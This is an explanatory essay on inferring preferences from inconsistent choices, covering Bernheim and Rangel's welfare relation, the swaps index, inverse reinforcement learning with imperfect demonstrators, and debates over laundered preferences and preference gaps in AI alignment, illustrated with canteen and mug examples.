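To correct for a bias, an observer needs a model of it, and often nobody has a good one. The observer can still look for something weaker than a utility function, such as a ranking that leaves some pairs of options unranked or a list of all the goals consistent with the behaviour.

Suppose a man eats at a canteen that serves soup, pie and salad but sometimes runs out of one. An observer records four of his lunches.

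| On the menu | He chooses |
|---|---|
| Soup, pie | Soup |
| Pie, salad | Pie |
| Soup, salad | Salad |
| Soup, pie, salad | Soup |

The first three choices form a cycle, so no utility function fits them unless he is indifferent between the dishes. Assume that he isn't.

### Options that never win

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2009) proposed keeping only the comparisons on which a person's choices never conflict. They count one option as better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. The man never chose pie when there was soup, and he never chose salad when there was pie, so soup is better than pie and pie is better than salad. But he took salad over soup at the third lunch and soup over salad at the fourth, so the definition does not rank those two.

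The relation is not transitive, but it cannot form a cycle if the observer knows what the man would choose from every menu. Suppose soup were better than pie, pie better than salad, and salad better than soup. If the canteen offered only these three, he could not choose any of them, because a better one would always be available. Since he does choose something, at least one of the three comparisons must be false. The same argument rules out longer cycles.

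The fourth lunch is therefore essential. The 2008 working paper uses the same pattern of four choices and points out that the relation becomes a cycle without the last one. The choice from the full menu also determines which two dishes are left unranked. If the man had taken pie that day, pie would be better than salad and salad better than soup, but soup and pie would be unranked.

Bernheim and Rangel designed the relation so that it never ranks anything on a menu above what the person took from it. They proved that every other relation with this property leaves more pairs unranked. The relation can also rank nothing on the menu above an option the person did not take. In one of their examples, someone picks strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavour, but takes nothing when there are thirty. Taking nothing may be best for this person, since they chose it from the full range,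 or strawberry may be, since they chose it when the decision was less overwhelming.

People also choose differently from the same menu depending on the default, the order of the options or the time of day. Bernheim and Rangel call such a feature an ancillary condition if it should not matter to someone choosing on the person's behalf. The hyperbolic discounter, for example, plans to wait for the larger payment but takes the smaller one when the time comes. If the time of choosing is an ancillary condition, the relation does not rank the two payments. An observer may discard one of the choices, for example because temptation distorted it, but cannot tell from the choices alone which one to discard.

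### How much stays open

A single mistaken choice can remove a comparison from the relation. If a man who wants soup has a 1 per cent chance of picking pie by accident at each lunch, there is a 63 per cent chance that he will do so at least once in 100 lunches. Once he does, the relation no longer ranks soup above pie. A Boltzmann-rational agent eventually picks every option from every menu, so in a long enough record of its choices, no option would rank above another. Bernheim and Rangel warn that if an observer counted every conceivable choice situation, the inconsistencies might make choice essentially useless as a guide.

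Real records seem to leave less open than this suggests. In *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bouacida and Martin (2021) applied two methods that assume no model of errors to standard laboratory and field data, and found usually little ambiguity about what to select from each menu. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported that Bernheim and Rangel's approach gave no clear guidance for most hypothetical patterns of demand but made tight predictions for most real people's patterns. The relation is therefore informative when people are already fairly consistent, as most subjects in these experiments are.

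A precise answer can still be wrong about what someone wants. The woman who says she wants to stop smoking lights a cigarette whenever she has one, so the relation inferred from her choices ranks smoking above not smoking. Bernheim and Rangel would accept this ranking unless the observer had grounds for discarding those choices, because they define welfare by what people choose, not by the goals behind their choices.

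### Counting swaps

Apesteguia and Ballester, in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, fill the gaps by looking for the complete ranking closest to the person's choices. For each possible ranking, they count how many options on the menu it places above the one the person took. The chosen option would have to swap places with each of these to come out on top. The swaps index is the lowest average that any ranking achieves:

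swaps index = min over rankings of Σ f(A, a) × (number of options in A ranked above a)

Here f(A, a) is the share of recorded choices in which the person faced menu A and chose a. The table gives the number of swaps for the man's four lunches.

| Ranking, best first | Soup or pie | Pie or salad | Soup or salad | All three | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup, pie, salad | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
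| Soup, salad, pie | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Salad, soup, pie | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Pie, soup, salad | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Pie, salad, soup | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Salad, pie, soup | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The closest ranking is soup, pie, salad. It needs one swap in four choices, so the index is 0.25. It agrees with Bernheim and Rangel's relation on two pairs. For the third pair, it places soup above salad, which means his choice of salad over soup counts as a mistake.

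The method selects the ranking that makes his mistakes few and small. If his true ranking were pie, salad, soup, taking soup from the full menu would count as two swaps, because two better dishes were available. The Houtman-Maks index would count it as one bad choice, the same as taking salad.

A low score on so few choices is poor evidence that he has a ranking at all, because three-quarters of people who picked at random from these four menus would need at most one swap.

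Apesteguia and Ballester proved that the method finds the true ranking, if there is one, when the record covers every menu and, for any two options, the person chooses the better one more often than the worse one when both are available. Any wrong ranking has two neighbouring options in the wrong order. Reversing them affects only the occasions when both were available and the person took one of them. Since the person took the better one more often, the reversal lowers the number of swaps. Repeating this step leads to the true ranking.

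The condition therefore allows frequent mistakes. A Boltzmann-rational agent with a low beta meets it, though an observer would need many choices to see that it does. The condition can fail if people overlook good options. Suppose a man likes soup best, but it is at the far end of the counter and he notices it at only 30 per cent of lunches. When the choice is between soup and pie, he will take pie 70 per cent of the time, and the index will rank pie first. The condition is also a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. It excludes the account on which the smoker always does what she least wants, but it also excludes the account on which she smokes because of a craving.

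The swaps index and Bernheim and Rangel's relation can contradict each other. Suppose that over 100 lunches another man chooses soup over pie 49 times, pie over salad 49 times, salad over soup once, and pie once when all three are available. The index ranks soup first and salad last, because that ranking requires the fewest swaps, two. But Bernheim and Rangel's relation puts salad above soup, because he never chose soup on the two days when both were available.

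The index ranks soup above salad on the basis of 98 lunches at which he could not have compared the two. That is reasonable if he has a ranking, because if he ranks soup above pie and pie above salad, he must also rank soup above salad. If he has no ranking, those lunches are not evidence about soup and salad, and the only direct comparison favours salad.

### Keeping every compatible reward function

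In IRL, an observer can avoid picking one reward function by keeping all those that fit. If the student revises every evening and the observer assumes she is optimal, this set contains every reward function for which

reward for revising + 0.9 × reward for the exam ≥ reward for the film

The observer can then rely on whatever is true of every reward function in the set. Under all of them, she would still revise if the film were less enjoyable. Only some of them imply that she would revise if someone cancelled the exam, so the observer knows not to predict what she would do in that case.

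The set is much less useful if she revises on only 67 per cent of evenings, because exact optimality then implies that she is indifferent. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to people who make mistakes. The observer specifies a limit on how far each demonstrator's average reward can fall short of the best possible. A reward function stays in the set if no demonstrator exceeds their limit under it.

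Suppose the observer fixes the scale by giving the film a value of 1, and declares that the student loses at most 0.25 an evening on average through her choices. If revising is worth more than the film, she loses the difference on the 33 per cent of evenings when she watches the film, so the difference is at most 0.25/0.33, or 0.76. If revising is worth less, she loses the difference on the 67 per cent of evenings when she revises, so the difference is at most 0.25/0.67, or 0.37. Revising is therefore worth between 0.63 and 1.76. A second student with the same rewards revises on 90 per cent of evenings, and the observer declares a limit of 0.1 for him, which puts the value between 0.89 and 2. Together, the two records narrow the range to between 0.89 and 1.76, which includes the true value of 1.7.

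The observer did not have to assume that either student was Boltzmann-rational, and adding demonstrators can only shrink the set. Kim and colleagues proved that the remaining error is small if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and has low declared limits. The error can also be small when nobody is close to optimal, if each badly wrong reward function violates some demonstrator's limit. This requires the declared limits to be nearly exact. They also constructed cases where methods that fit a single reward function, including one based on the Boltzmann formula, stay wrong by a fixed amount while the set's error becomes arbitrarily small.

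The results depend on the declared limits being high enough. If the observer had declared 0.1 for the first student, the range would have been 0.85 to 1.30, which excludes the true value. The observer can't determine the limit from behaviour alone. An observer who believes the smoker enjoys cigarettes would set it at zero, while one who believes she smokes from craving would set it high. As in ordinary IRL, the set always contains a reward function under which all actions are equally good, so Kim and colleagues need further rules to pick out a useful one.

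### Is there a consistent agent underneath?

Using the swaps index means assuming that the man has a ranking and sometimes fails to act on it. Many behavioural economists make a similar assumption when they evaluate policies. They try to work out what people would prefer if they had full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control, and they measure welfare by those preferences.

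In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object that this treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Their example is Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is more prominent. They imagine a SuperReasoner with Joe's feelings but none of his limitations. He knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but knowing this may not settle how to weigh health against pleasure. If it doesn't, he makes no error of reasoning by taking whichever is more prominent. Removing all of Joe's errors could therefore leave his choices as dependent on the display as before.

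Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for the same electricity, where the price gives an objective standard. Joe's case has no such standard. The psychological explanation of his choices is that he gives more weight to what he is attending to, and this explanation does not require a true preference.

Hausman defended laundered preferences by supposing that Joe cares about his health and deeply regrets his sugar binges. We can then conclude that Joe prefers fruit without assuming that there is another agent inside him. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) reply in *‘On the Econ within’* that Joe's regrets also depend on where he is. He regrets the cake in front of the mirror, but he might have regretted the fruit in the cafeteria if he had brought too little money for cake, so someone still has to decide which regret counts.

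*The Econ within or the Econ above* offers a different defence, defining a person's laundered preferences as those of the most similar possible person whose beliefs, intentions and preferences are consistent with each other. This requires a standard of consistency, but no hidden mental process that meets it. The definition answers the charge of inventing an inner agent well, but it may not give a unique result. Without the fourth lunch, for example, three different rankings of soup, pie and salad would each need one swap. Similarly, Joe would be consistent if he always took cake or always took fruit. An intention to stay healthy could break the tie, but Joe may also value spontaneity and small pleasures.

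Any way of measuring Joe's welfare therefore involves a value judgement. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026) argue in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices* that theorists should state that judgement openly. An economist who holds that the display cannot affect what is good for Joe has to overrule some of his choices, while one who respects all of them has to accept that what is good for him changes with the display. An essay published by LSE suggests treating inconsistent choices as mistakes only if there is a specific reason to, such as a false belief. This rule is sensible for Joe, who knows what he is choosing between, but it doesn't settle where the cafeteria manager should put the cake and fruit.

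### Gaps and norms

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people's preferences have real gaps. Suppose a woman can stay in a democracy, where she may fall into poverty, or move to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option without finding them equally good. If they were equally good, a £100 grant for staying would make her prefer to stay, but it probably wouldn't. An ordinary utility function cannot represent this, because it assigns each option a number, so one option must score higher or the two must be equal.

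One alternative is to give each option a range of utilities, and to count one option as better only if its whole range is above the other's. If staying has a range of 4 to 9 and moving has a range of 3 to 8, neither counts as better, even if the range for staying rises slightly to 4.1 to 9.1. Another is to keep a separate score for each value, such as freedom and security, and to combine the scores only when the person does.

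An assistant still has to act when its model of a person's preferences leaves some options unranked. Spizzirri (2026) points out in *The Specification Trap* that picking one of these options requires a hidden weighting, an arbitrary choice or a human decision. This is a fair objection to the idea that richer models of preference remove the conflict. But the assistant can at least use the gaps in the ranking to recognise when to leave the decision to the person.

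Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also propose a way to interpret mistakes. They would assume that people use their limited time and attention sensibly, and would give more weight to decisions made after longer thought. On this view, the £200 the smoker spends on a course to quit may be better evidence of what she wants than a cigarette she lights from habit. They hope this assumption will avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. It could do so only as a normative assumption, but it is more plausible than a preference for short programs.

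Their larger proposal is that AI systems should follow standards suited to their role, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on, rather than aim to maximise anyone's preferences. The smoker's household assistant might then have to follow her instructions, answer honestly and leave her cigarettes alone unless she asks it to lock them away. It could follow these rules without deciding whether she smokes from craving. However, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that judging whether an action is helpful involves estimating the goals of the person it is meant to help. A helpful assistant would therefore still have to make some inferences, though norms can limit the damage from wrong ones.

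### Which utility function, or whether there is one

An observer who is unsure what Joe wants might start with a 50 per cent probability that he prefers cake and 50 per cent that he prefers fruit. These probabilities express uncertainty about which ranking he has. Because they add up to 100 per cent, the observer has given zero probability to Joe having no ranking, so no evidence could lead the observer to that conclusion. Spizzirri makes the same distinction about conflicting values, between not knowing the right weighting and there being "no right weighting to know".

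The observer can add the hypothesis that Joe takes whatever is at the front. Suppose he does so on 20 visits, ten with cake at the front and ten with fruit. If he chose by a fixed ranking plus noise, and the display had no effect, the probability of these choices would be at most one in a million. Under the new hypothesis, it is close to one. The observer should conclude that the display matters, but Joe could still have a slight preference that the display overrides each time.

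Some people also want their preferences to vary. *Do I contradict myself?* gives the example of someone whose favourite film depends on their mood, and who would not want their moods to stop changing. A fixed ranking of films would misrepresent this person, even if it predicted their average choices well.

The difference matters when a machine has to decide whether to keep asking. In an experiment described by Infante and colleagues, students who already had a coffee mug typically wanted $7.12 to give it up, while those who could choose between a mug and money typically valued the mug at $3.12. Suppose one student would have given both answers. By Bernheim and Rangel's definition, the mug is better for her than any sum below $3.12 and worse than any sum above $7.12, and the sums in between are not ranked against it. If she has a true value that the wording obscures, better questions may narrow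 the range. If she has none, a machine that keeps asking will eventually get a single figure, but different questions could have produced another. It would then be better for the machine to ask her when someone makes an offer than to sell the mug for the average of $5.12.
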